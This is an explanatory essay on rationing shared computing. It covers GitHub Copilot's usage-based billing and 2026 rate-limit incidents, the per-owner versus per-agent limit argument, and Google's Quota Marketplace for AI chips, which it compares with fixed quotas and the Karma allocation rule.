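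The reaction was mostly angry. SoylentNews (2026), reposting an article from The Register, quotes a Pro+ subscriber who had used about 8 per cent of the month's credits in two hours and expected to run out in less than two days. At that rate, the credits would last 25 hours of use, or about three working days. Another developer had spent more than $6 on a single request. Others planned to leave for Anthropic, OpenAI or cheaper services.

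Tom's Hardware's *Github Copilot customers report up to 100-fold price hikes* cites even larger estimates. People shocked by their bills are the most likely to post about them, so these reports don't show what a typical subscriber pays. Jacobs also quotes a developer who used only 161 credits in a productive day by making small, deliberate changes. GitHub had warned that heavy users of agents would probably pay more, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the GitHub Copilot pricing changes*.

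Heavy users lose money under the new terms, as users did under a toll in the server example. But part of GitHub's charge covers computing costs that the company used to cover itself. It's impossible to tell how much of the charge is profit without knowing GitHub's actual costs.

Unpredictable bills are a separate problem. Subscribers can choose between models, which range from about $1.25 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4 nano to $30 for GPT-5.5, but the agent largely decides how many files to read and how often to retry a failed test. The subscriber pays the bill, so unless the agent knows the price and has instructions to economise, its incentives are much the same as under the flat fee. Experiments on whether agents restrain themselves without a price are therefore still relevant to how agents behave within a session.

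Companies face a similar problem among their employees. GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises* gives the example of a company with 100 Copilot Business users, who share 190,000 credits. Heavy users can use what light users leave, so fewer credits are wasted, but one developer's agents can also use up credits that colleagues were counting on. The company can prevent this by setting a budget for each user, in which case it acts as an operator itself, with GitHub as its supplier.

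Anthropic also sells flat-fee subscriptions, and in April 2026 it restricted their use with agents made by other developers. GitHub's limits counted tokens, whereas this restriction depends on which program uses them. It can affect someone who runs another developer's agent for ten minutes but not someone who runs Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, for hours within the ordinary limits. Anthropic must also recognise the program, which might disguise itself, as some crawlers do. *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans* (Willison, 2026) describes confusion that month over whether Claude Code would require a $100 plan and notes that Anthropic had held off for the moment, although Tom's Hardware later wrote as if the change had gone ahead.

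### Eleven agents with one owner

A token bucket is a common form of rate limit that allows short bursts but restricts use over longer periods. The tokens in this case are permits. Suppose a bucket holds up to 60 permits and gains one every second until it is full. Each request uses one permit, and a request that finds the bucket empty has to wait or fail. An agent that has been idle can send 60 requests at once and then one per second. In any period of t seconds, it can send at most

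60 + t

requests, or 3,660 in an hour. The size of the bucket limits bursts, and the refill rate limits long-term use. By contrast, a cap of 3,600 requests an hour that resets on the hour lets an agent send 3,600 just before the reset and another 3,600 just after it.

The operator also has to decide who gets a bucket. If every agent has its own, an owner with eleven agents can send 660 requests at once and then 11 per second. The same problem arises if the operator divides a fixed capacity equally among agents. If ten owners share a server, and one runs eleven agents while the others run one each, that owner gets 11/20 of the capacity and each of the others gets 1/20.

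| Agents run by the one owner | That owner's share | Share of each other owner | That owner's share under a per-owner limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 11 | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| 91 | 91% | 1% | 10% |

As long as an extra agent costs little, every owner has a reason to add some. If all ten owners run eleven agents, each again gets a tenth of the capacity but has eleven agents to maintain. A limit per owner removes this incentive, because an owner with eleven agents gets only a tenth of the capacity for all of them to share.

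Fernandez (2026), in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems*, proves the general result that if an allocator treats all N agents equally and ignores who owns them, an owner with m agents receives m/N of what the agents use. That share approaches 1 as the owner adds agents. In a simulation with three owners, an owner with eight of the twelve agents got 66.7 per cent under equal treatment of agents, but 33.3 per cent under a quota for each owner. The simulation confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how many extra agents real owners would create.

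The finding that Fernandez describes as an impossibility applies only to allocators that ignore ownership. An allocator that totals use across each owner's agents can be fair to owners while giving them no advantage from extra agents.

In the model, each agent has a fixed quota and total capacity is the sum of the quotas, so each new agent increases capacity. Adding agents doesn't increase a real server's capacity. Suppose a server can process 1,000 requests, and ten owners each have one agent with a quota of 100. If one owner adds ten more agents, the quotas would total 2,000. If the operator then halves every quota to protect the server, that owner's total still rises from 100 requests to 550, while each of the other nine owners falls from 100 to 50.

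A fixed quota per owner can also waste capacity. If five of the ten owners have nothing to do, the other five can still use only a tenth of the server each, and half of it stands idle. Each active owner then accounts for a fifth of actual use, which exceeds the ceiling of 1/10 because Fernandez defines it as a share of use rather than capacity. The paper also considers a weighted queue, in which an owner's eleven agents would each have a weight of 1/11. Such a queue can let active owners use the capacity that idle ones leave.

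Fernandez assumes that the set of agents stays fixed and that the operator knows who owns each one. Without that knowledge, the owner of eleven agents can register them under eleven names and get 11/20 again, because the operator sees 20 owners. The operator must also decide what counts as an owner. Equal shares for a student and a company with 5,000 programmers would satisfy the theorem, but few people would call them fair.

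Under Copilot's weekly limit, subscribers could not get more tokens by running more agents, because the limit counted each subscriber's total use. Eleven equally busy agents reached it eleven times as fast as one. Credits work the same way, but the bonus on individual plans gives anyone who can hold two accounts more use for the same money. A second Pro+ subscription costs $39 and includes $70 of use, while $39 of extra credits buys only $39 of use.

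IlSoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot apre agli agenti autonomi* describes an option, introduced in October 2026, that lets companies' automated agents use Copilot without an employee's login. GitHub attributes the agents' requests to the organisation that installed them and bills it according to their use. The organisation's spending limits still apply.

### Limits that caused failures

An operator can set a limit at the wrong level even when the limit has the right owner. In early February 2026, GitHub set its rate limits for the new model Claude Opus 4.6 below actual demand. The launch went smoothly, but the next day a surge of European traffic reached the limits. According to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026), about half of users had requests fail over nearly an hour and a half. A configuration error also kept them from seeing a warning about high usage.

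GitHub ended the incident by raising the limits. It also mentioned adding capacity in its updates, so the old limits may have been protecting a model that was short of capacity. The incident isn't among the six in GitHub's availability report for February 2026, so its monthly reports may undercount failures of this kind.

On 9 April, one installation of GitHub's coding agent exceeded its limit, and a bug imposed the limit on everyone. An update to another program had tripled or quadrupled requests to an internal service, so the limit was reached sooner. According to GitHub's incident report of April 2026, 84 per cent of requests for new agent sessions were delayed, and waits reached 54 minutes, compared with the usual 15 to 40 seconds. About 22,700 tasks started late or failed. A second bug kept the restriction in place after it should have expired. GitHub fixed the problem by turning off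 the faulty mechanism and tying each limit to a single installation.

GitHub's faulty limit was too broad, so one customer's heavy use shut out others who had stayed within their own limits. The example with eleven agents shows the opposite mistake, where a limit on each agent is too narrow because one owner can multiply it by running more agents.

On 27 April, anonymous scraping designed to avoid the rate limits got around them altogether. It came from over 600,000 internet addresses, according to GitHub's availability report for April 2026, and made up 30 per cent of the day's search traffic but arrived within four hours. If the other 70 per cent was spread evenly over the day, the scraping raised the load in those hours to about 3.6 times normal. For nearly two hours, up to 65 per cent of searches failed in some parts of GitHub.

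All these requests carried matching information about their sender, so GitHub could in principle have treated them as coming from one source. Its monitoring had not flagged the increase as a risk, and engineers discovered the scraping only while dealing with the overload. They blocked the traffic, and GitHub later added controls that can restrict anonymous visitors to protect registered users.

Two incidents in August 2026 show why a single fixed limit may not be enough. On 6 August, GitHub Actions, the company's service for running automated jobs, failed after a routine update briefly reduced its capacity. During the recovery, engineers had to raise internal rate limits that were slowing the processing of waiting jobs. On 26 August, a burst of work overloaded a database behind the same service. According to GitHub's availability report for August 2026, engineers first set the emergency limits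 slightly too high to protect the database. They later raised the limits step by step as it recovered. GitHub plans to add an automatic mechanism that reduces incoming work when the database shows signs of stress.

### The August outage and later changes

The largest August outage, on the 17th, lasted almost eight hours and affected the website, logins, Actions and Copilot. Traffic had reached a new peak, and one component in a data centre failed to scale with it. Login errors then spread to other services. GitHub called this a capacity failure and said no change to its code or configuration had caused it. But ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements* explains that the automatic scaling policy was already wrong, because it monitored a service but not the helper program that reached its limit first.

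Retries then made recovery harder, much as they did for the simulated server whose clients kept repeating unanswered requests. Requests to the service that gives Copilot users access rose from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. Engineers had to block some retries before they could restore normal traffic. GitHub has since begun to limit how often its services retry and to vary how long they wait before trying again.

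Metering had been in force for eleven weeks by then, but it covered only part of the load. Copilot credits pay for the tokens that models process, not for commits or pull requests, and agents from other companies can also work on code stored at GitHub. The outage therefore does not show whether the new prices restrained Copilot's users. For the rest of its services, GitHub relied mainly on expanding capacity. It had added more than three million processor cores and as much hardware as its existing data centres could power. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, carried about 58 per cent of the platform's load, up from 12 per cent in May.

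Alejandro Forero Cuervo, an engineer who helped develop overload protection at Google, thinks blaming a lack of capacity misses the point. In a comment that Tsai reproduces in *GitHub Outage* (2026), he argues that every large system will sometimes have an overloaded part. When that happens, the system should refuse the least important requests, tell clients to slow down, and keep one customer's excess from affecting the others. GitHub's report for August describes similar work under way, so the two approaches are compatible. Refusing the least important requests requires someone to rank them, whereas the lottery in the two-server experiment refused jobs at random.

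GitHub reopened Copilot gradually. Individuals could subscribe again from 17 June, although GitHub warned in *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026) that some plans might not be available immediately. New business customers who paid by credit card or PayPal had to wait until 1 September. From then on, they had to pay for each user before that user got access, and GitHub strengthened its checks on new accounts. GitHub gave service reliability as the reason for both changes, which also make it more expensive for one customer to pose as many.

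Bhatia's *GitHub to developers* reports that on 28 October GitHub dropped the Copilot subscription requirement for its Enterprise customers, who can now pay only for the credits they use. These customers pay for every metered task, while subscribers pay nothing extra until they use up their allowance. In November, GitHub made its agent workflows generally available within Actions, with budget controls that InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) highlights.

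Failures continued through the autumn. *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) records eight incidents in October, compared with ten in April and five in August. These counts are a poor measure of reliability because they give a short disruption the same weight as the outage of 17 August.

Credits are also a poor way to prevent overload at particular times. The charge for a task depends on the model and the number of tokens, so it is the same at the daily peak as at night. Customers whose work could wait save nothing by waiting, and GitHub still has to refuse or delay requests when too many arrive at once.

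## Google's internal market for AI chips

Google's teams train AI models on chips whose prices, unlike Copilot's charges, change about once a minute. Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues (2026) designed the market that sets these prices and describe it in *Quota Marketplace*. The market divides several hundred thousand chips, at least a tenth of Google's AI chips, among teams from all the company's business units. Chip time is a flow resource, like server time.

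Google's older method gives each business unit a fixed pool of chips, which managers divide among its teams every three or six months. A team that suddenly needs more has to negotiate, and one that needs less has little reason to give chips back. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier market that Google tried, designed in 2009, in which teams bid for long-term quotas. Quota Marketplace guarantees no long-term quota, which suits training jobs because most of them can stop and resume later.

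### Credits, income and market weights

Teams pay for chips with credits, a currency used only for this purpose. The managers of a business unit decide how many credits each team earns per hour, and a team's balance shrinks as it uses chips. Teams choose which chips to buy, and can spend their credits on any type of chip in any data centre.

Each unit issues its own credits, much as a country issues its own currency. Google's top managers give the unit a market weight, which fixes the total purchasing power of its teams. If unit k has a weight of W_k and issues C_k credits an hour, each credit is worth

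W_k ÷ C_k

in a common unit. Suppose a unit with a weight of 600 pays three teams 100 credits an hour each. Each credit is worth 2, so each team has 200 to spend. If the unit doubles all three incomes, each credit is worth 1 and nothing has changed. If it doubles only the first team's income, it issues 400 credits worth 1.5 each. The first team then has 300 to spend, and the other two have 150 each.

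Sivan and colleagues see it as an advantage that credits are not zero-sum, because a manager can raise one team's income without choosing a team to take chips from. This helps the manager avoid a dispute, but chips are still limited, so other teams still lose. In the example, inflation reduces the other two teams' purchasing power by a quarter.

Invented currencies have a poor record in computing. In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (2005), Shneidman, Ng and colleagues warned that heavy users run out of credits, others hoard them, and newcomers who arrive with fresh credits cause inflation. They suggested using real money. Google does this at the level of business units, which buy their market weight with dollars they could otherwise spend on staff or equipment. Teams only handle credits.

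### One round of the market

A user starts a job in the usual way, and it joins the team's queue. A program, the automated bidder, then works down the queue, estimates what each job would cost, and adds up a bid for each type of chip. Users can set a maximum price for a job, and a team can cap its bids at a multiple of its income. Most keep the default settings. A dashboard shows everyone the current price of each chip type and several months of price history.

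A team's demand is the number of chips its queued jobs need, and its bid is the number of credits it will spend in that round. It receives

allocation = min(demand, bid ÷ price)

The clearing price is the price at which these allocations add up to the supply, or zero if there are enough chips for everybody. The table shows three invented teams at three possible prices.

| Team | Chips wanted | Bid | Chips at a price of 1 | Chips at a price of 2 | Chips at a price of 2.5 |
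|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 24 |
| C | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 130 | 220 | 130 | 100 | 84 |

With 100 chips available, the market clears at a price of 2 credits per chip. Teams A and B spend their whole bids and get fewer chips than they wanted. Team C gets all 20 chips it wanted for 40 credits and keeps its other 20 credits. It had offered up to 3 credits per chip, so it would get all 20 at any price up to 3.

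Suppose a sudden rise in customer traffic forces Google to take back 16 chips. The price rises to 2.5 credits per chip, and team A loses ten chips, team B loses six and team C loses none, without a manager having to decide who gives up what. If the supply instead stays at 100 chips and team B raises its bid to 100 credits, the price is again 2.5, but A and B now get 40 chips each. B's ten extra chips come from A, and C pays 50 credits for the same 20 chips.

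The real calculation is more complicated because some business units own chips from before the market existed. A unit pays nothing for these, buys any others at the market price, and charges its teams the average cost per chip. Suppose teams A, B and C belong to a unit that owns 60 of the 100 chips and buys the other 40 at 5 credits each. The unit pays 200 credits in total, so it charges its teams 2 credits for each of the 100 chips.

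This arrangement allocates chips inefficiently. A job worth 3 credits per chip runs in this unit, while a job worth 4 waits in a unit that owns no chips and pays 5. The cause is similar to that of crowding under open access, in that a team pays the average cost of a chip instead of the cost of one more. Sivan and colleagues keep these holdings for legacy reasons and leave them out of their proofs.

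### What the occupancy figures show

Sivan and colleagues measure the effect of the market by comparing the market with a static pool of similar size that uses the same popular type of chip. Each pool has hundreds of thousands of chips.

| Average share of chips | Quota Marketplace | Static pool |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 93% | 75% |
| In opportunistic use | 5.67% | 33.5% |
| In prioritised use (the difference) | 87.3% | 41.5% |

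Prioritised jobs run within their team's quota, while opportunistic jobs run without a quota on chips that happen to be free. Sivan and colleagues liken opportunistic allocation to handing out chips at random.

Overall use is about 24 per cent higher in the market than under static quotas, and prioritised use is more than twice as high. But the second difference is partly due to how the two systems define a quota. A static quota can be months old, so a team with an urgent new job may have to run it opportunistically. The market gives out new quotas every minute to teams that have jobs waiting, so nearly everything that runs there counts as prioritised. The higher prioritised use shows that quotas match current demand and bids, but it doesn't measure whether the jobs were worth more to Google.

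The designers of the market also chose the comparison, which covers one chip type and two pools that Google didn't fill at random. Teams that need guaranteed chips have a reason to prefer a static pool, and may keep some idle on purpose. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of prices. A program that moved idle chips between business units every minute, without charging for them, might also have closed most of the gap. And because the alternative was fixed quotas, the difference of 18 percentage points doesn't show how the market would compare with open access.

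A chip can also count as in use while producing nothing useful. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens at Google. A job that needs 64 chips can't make progress until it has all of them, so the chips it already holds do nothing. A job that loses its chips to another job also loses any work it has done since it last saved its progress. If it saves every hour and stops 50 minutes after a save, those 50 minutes count as use but produce nothing.

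Wongpanich and colleagues found that jobs of every size scored above 95 per cent on having all their chips at once, so the first problem is probably small. The second may be larger in the market, which interrupts jobs somewhat more often than static pools do. Still, this seems unlikely to cancel the market's lead, because the market would have to waste 19 per cent of the chip time in use while the static pool wasted none.

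A full pool may also be running the wrong jobs. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, David Luan, who led Google's work on large language models for a year, recalls an earlier credit market at the Brain lab. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to run theirs, which amounts to a side agreement. The market could have had this problem even when it was 93 per cent full. Luan believes this is why OpenAI got to GPT-3 first, though he is hardly neutral, as he had worked at OpenAI and was running another AI company when he gave this account. Google's managers can now give such a project more income directly.

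The better evidence that prices matter comes from the arrival of new chips. When Google added a new type to a market pool and a static pool at the same time, use in the market pool rose almost as fast as the supply, while use in the static pool lagged well behind. Nobody had made a broad announcement. In another case, a new type was very cheap at first because few teams wanted it, and using it meant adapting their software. Its price then rose nearly to that of a comparable older type, as users noticed the low price and told one another by chat and email.

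In the two-server experiment, which had no prices, agents tended to either avoid or crowd the recovered server. A low price gives users a reason to try an unfamiliar resource, and the price rises as they crowd in.

The market also uses chips that Google used to leave partly idle. Some are a reserve for surges in customer traffic, and others have arrived before they are due to go to the business unit that ordered them. Google can lend these chips to the market because it can get them back within minutes. Throughout a ten-week period, the loans added at least 25 per cent to the market's capacity. This gain may be as important as the higher occupancy, but it depends more on fast reallocation than on prices.

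### Safeguards and faults

Prices that change every minute could force jobs to stop and start constantly. To prevent this, the market limits each team's bid to a rate it could keep paying for 120 minutes. A team with 300 credits and no income, for example, can bid at most 150 an hour. The limit stops a team from spending all its savings in a brief burst. It also protects against a delay in the accounts, which the system updates only every five minutes. Interruptions are still more common than in static pools because a team that can't match a higher price loses chips.

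Another fault is that the market treats all chips of one type as a single supply, wherever they are. Sivan and colleagues considered separate markets for each location, but small locations had erratic prices and about 3 per cent lower occupancy. With a single market, a team can win enough quota and still find no free chips where its job has to run, which happens in about 10 per cent of cases. In about another 1 per cent, enough chips are free but they don't form the right shape. A 64-chip job, for example, may need a block of four by four by four.

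A typical market cycle originally took 100 seconds, and Google has cut this to under 30. Sivan and colleagues estimate that the delay between submitting a job and starting it also wasted 1.3 per cent of the chips' capacity.

One program runs the entire market, so a failure could affect every team. If the program stops, the scheduler, which places jobs on chips, keeps using the last valid quotas. Jobs continue, but the quotas gradually go out of date and more chips go to opportunistic use. A faulty update that keeps running could do more damage than a stoppage, so engineers test changes by replaying past rounds and can introduce them for one chip type at a time.

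Business units could also manipulate the currency. A unit with a weight of 600 might issue 600 credits an hour for a while, let its teams save them, and then issue only 300. Each new credit would be worth 2 instead of 1. If the saved credits also rose to 2, the teams' savings would double although the unit's weight had not changed. Google could give each credit the exchange rate of the day it was issued, but then credits in the same account would have different values. It could reduce the balances instead, but teams would complain about losing credits through no choice of their own. Sivan and colleagues have not settled on a solution.

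A team could also raise prices for everybody at no cost to itself by queuing a job that needs every chip of one type in one place and is programmed to stop as soon as it starts. The job would almost never run, and the market charges teams only for the chips they use. Charging for allocations would prevent this, but teams would then sometimes pay for chips that they couldn't use because of the location problem.

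Google could also charge each job for the harm it does to other jobs, as the toll of 8 does in the server example. Each job would then have its own price, which users would find hard to understand. For now, Google relies on a policy that forbids employees from intentionally disrupting others. A company that sells computing time to strangers could not rely on such a policy.

### When jobs differ in value

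Sivan and colleagues judge allocators by two standards, Pareto efficiency and max-min fairness. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no other possible allocation would make someone better off and nobody worse off. An allocation that leaves a chip idle while a team could use it is not Pareto efficient. Max-min fairness makes the smallest share as large as possible, without giving anybody more than they can use. If six units are available and three users want 1, 2 and 5, the max-min fair allocation is 1, 2 and 3. In a company, the shares also depend on each team's priority.

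Max-min fairness in each period can be unfair over time. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three users who share six units for five periods. Each wants ten units in total, but at different times.

| Rule | User | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min in each period | A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
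| | B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Karma | A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| | B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 8 |

User C needs little at first and a lot later, when everybody else also wants units. Under Karma, each user in this example has one guaranteed unit per period and spends one credit on each additional unit. Users earn credits when others borrow their spare units, and everyone receives some free credits each period. When units are short, users with the most credits get them first, so C catches up. *Credit Fairness* (2026) notes that without the guaranteed units, Karma is the same as a rule that maximises the smallest total any user has received so far.

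Karma is a chip-hour rule, meaning it allocates resources according to how much each user has already had. Users can't gain by overstating their needs, and they don't have to say what a job is worth, which is convenient when units are worth about the same. But the rule always charges one credit per unit, so users can't show that one job matters more than another.

Suppose two teams share two chips for two rounds, and each wants both chips in both rounds. For team 1, a chip is worth 10 in the first round and 1 in the second. For team 2, these values are reversed. Their requests look identical, so a chip-hour rule gives each team one chip per round, for a total value of 11 per team. If team 1 had both chips in the first round and team 2 had both in the second, each team would get 20.

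The teams could reach that result by asking for chips only in the round they care about. But Sivan and colleagues show that such strategies can also leave chips idle. Suppose team 1 values a chip at 4 in the first round and 10 in the second, while team 2 wants chips only in the second round, at 10 each. If team 1 takes both chips in the first round, it gains 8 but loses its place in the queue, so team 2 gets both chips in the second. If team 1 asks for nothing in the first round, it gets one chip in the second, worth 10. Team 1 therefore does better by leaving idle two chips that it could have used.

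In a market where each team has two credits, foresees the prices and takes them as given, a chip would cost 0.57 credits in the first round and 1.43 in the second. Team 1 would buy both first-round chips and 60 per cent of one chip's time in the second round, and team 2 would buy the remaining second-round time. Each team would get a value of 14, compared with 10 under the chip-hour rule.

A general proof shows that the market is Pareto efficient. If another allocation made one team better off and none worse off, its chips would cost more in total at the market's prices, because otherwise the teams would have bought them already. But both allocations divide the same chips, so their total cost must be equal, and no such allocation can exist.

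The proof assumes that teams correctly predict their own needs and future prices, that no team is big enough to affect prices, and that demand is always at least as high as supply. It also covers only one type of chip and leaves out chips that units own. Google's real market has many types of chips, including some that units own, and its users mostly leave the bidder on its default settings, so the proof doesn't show that this market is Pareto efficient.

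The market's fairness guarantee is looser. If a team pays at most f times the average price, it gets at least 1/f of its fair share. For example, a team with 10 per cent of the credits that pays 25 per cent more than average gets at least 8 per cent of the chips. A chip-hour rule can do worse when a team needs its whole share at once. Suppose four equal teams share four chips for four rounds, and one team needs all four chips in the first round and none later. Without information about later demand, the rule gives that team one chip, a quarter of its fair share. In the market, the team can spend all its credits in the first round.

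Experiments with people give some support to bidding with credits. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024), participants bid credits that they could not trade. Despite its name, this scheme is closer to Google's market than to the rule of Vuppalapati and colleagues. All but the lowest tenth of participants, ranked by how much they gained, did better than they would have under random allocation, and 80 per cent did better than they would have by taking turns. The lowest tenth did worse than under random allocation, although most of this loss disappeared when the analysis excluded people who had dropped out. Google's figures do not include a comparable breakdown of gains and losses by team.

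### What an open-access experiment could add

Google allows something close to open access for its lowest-priority jobs. According to *Google Borg* (2017), Borg, a system that runs jobs in Google's data centres, gives everyone unlimited quota at the lowest priority, but a more important job can stop these jobs at any time. Opportunistic jobs on AI chips seem to work in much the same way. Experiments in which agents take what they like may reflect how users compete for this leftover capacity. It made up a third of the static pool but less than 6 per cent of the market.

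Open-access experiments are less useful for predicting how people behave once they need a quota. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2015) reports that many users buy more quota than they need to protect against future shortages. Google responded by selling more low-priority quota than it could honour all at once. An open-access experiment would not have revealed this habit, because its participants have no quota to hoard.

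PlanetLab, a computer network shared by researchers at many institutions, offers a rough version of the comparison missing from Google's figures. It divided each machine among whoever was using it. Shneidman and colleagues, who include one of the designers of Quota Marketplace, reported that the load was many times the capacity. Overlapping experiments could make one another's measurements useless. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* describes an auction that researchers then tried on PlanetLab. Some users could not accept the uncertainty of bidding, so the designers added an option to buy time immediately at a higher price. PlanetLab's users had no common employer, and no manager could set priorities among them.

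Within a Google team, the credit balance is a shared resource, like the pooled Copilot credits of a company's employees. A team's administrator can reorder the queue but may not notice every wasteful job. If AI agents submit the jobs, it matters whether they limit their use without being forced to, which GovSim tests. Overuse has milder consequences than on GovSim's lake, because a team that has spent all its credits still receives its usual income the next hour.

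That income also changes who gains from the price. It is the kind of compensation needed under Weitzman's result, and it doesn't depend on how many chips a team has used. Together, the teams can always buy all the chips in the market. Which teams gain depends on the incomes and weights that managers choose, so an experiment without managers can't be used to predict it.

An experimenter could still learn things that Google's figures can't show by giving simulated teams jobs of known value. The teams would run the jobs under open access, fixed quotas, Karma and a market, with the same supply of chips each time. The open-access runs would show how much value is lost when nobody rations the chips. Comparing the other three would show how much of that loss each rule prevents, and whether prices do better than frequent reallocation alone. The experimenter would have to invent the job values that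 managers at Google have to judge.

Such experiments would not settle how many chips should be available for the teams to share. Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reports that Google's own AI researchers have to queue for its computing because it has become so valuable to outside customers. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* adds that Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, blames this on an internal market that rations computing by managers' seniority. Quota Marketplace would reproduce that ranking if managers based incomes on it. When Google rents more chips to other companies, the market divides the remaining chips at a higher price.
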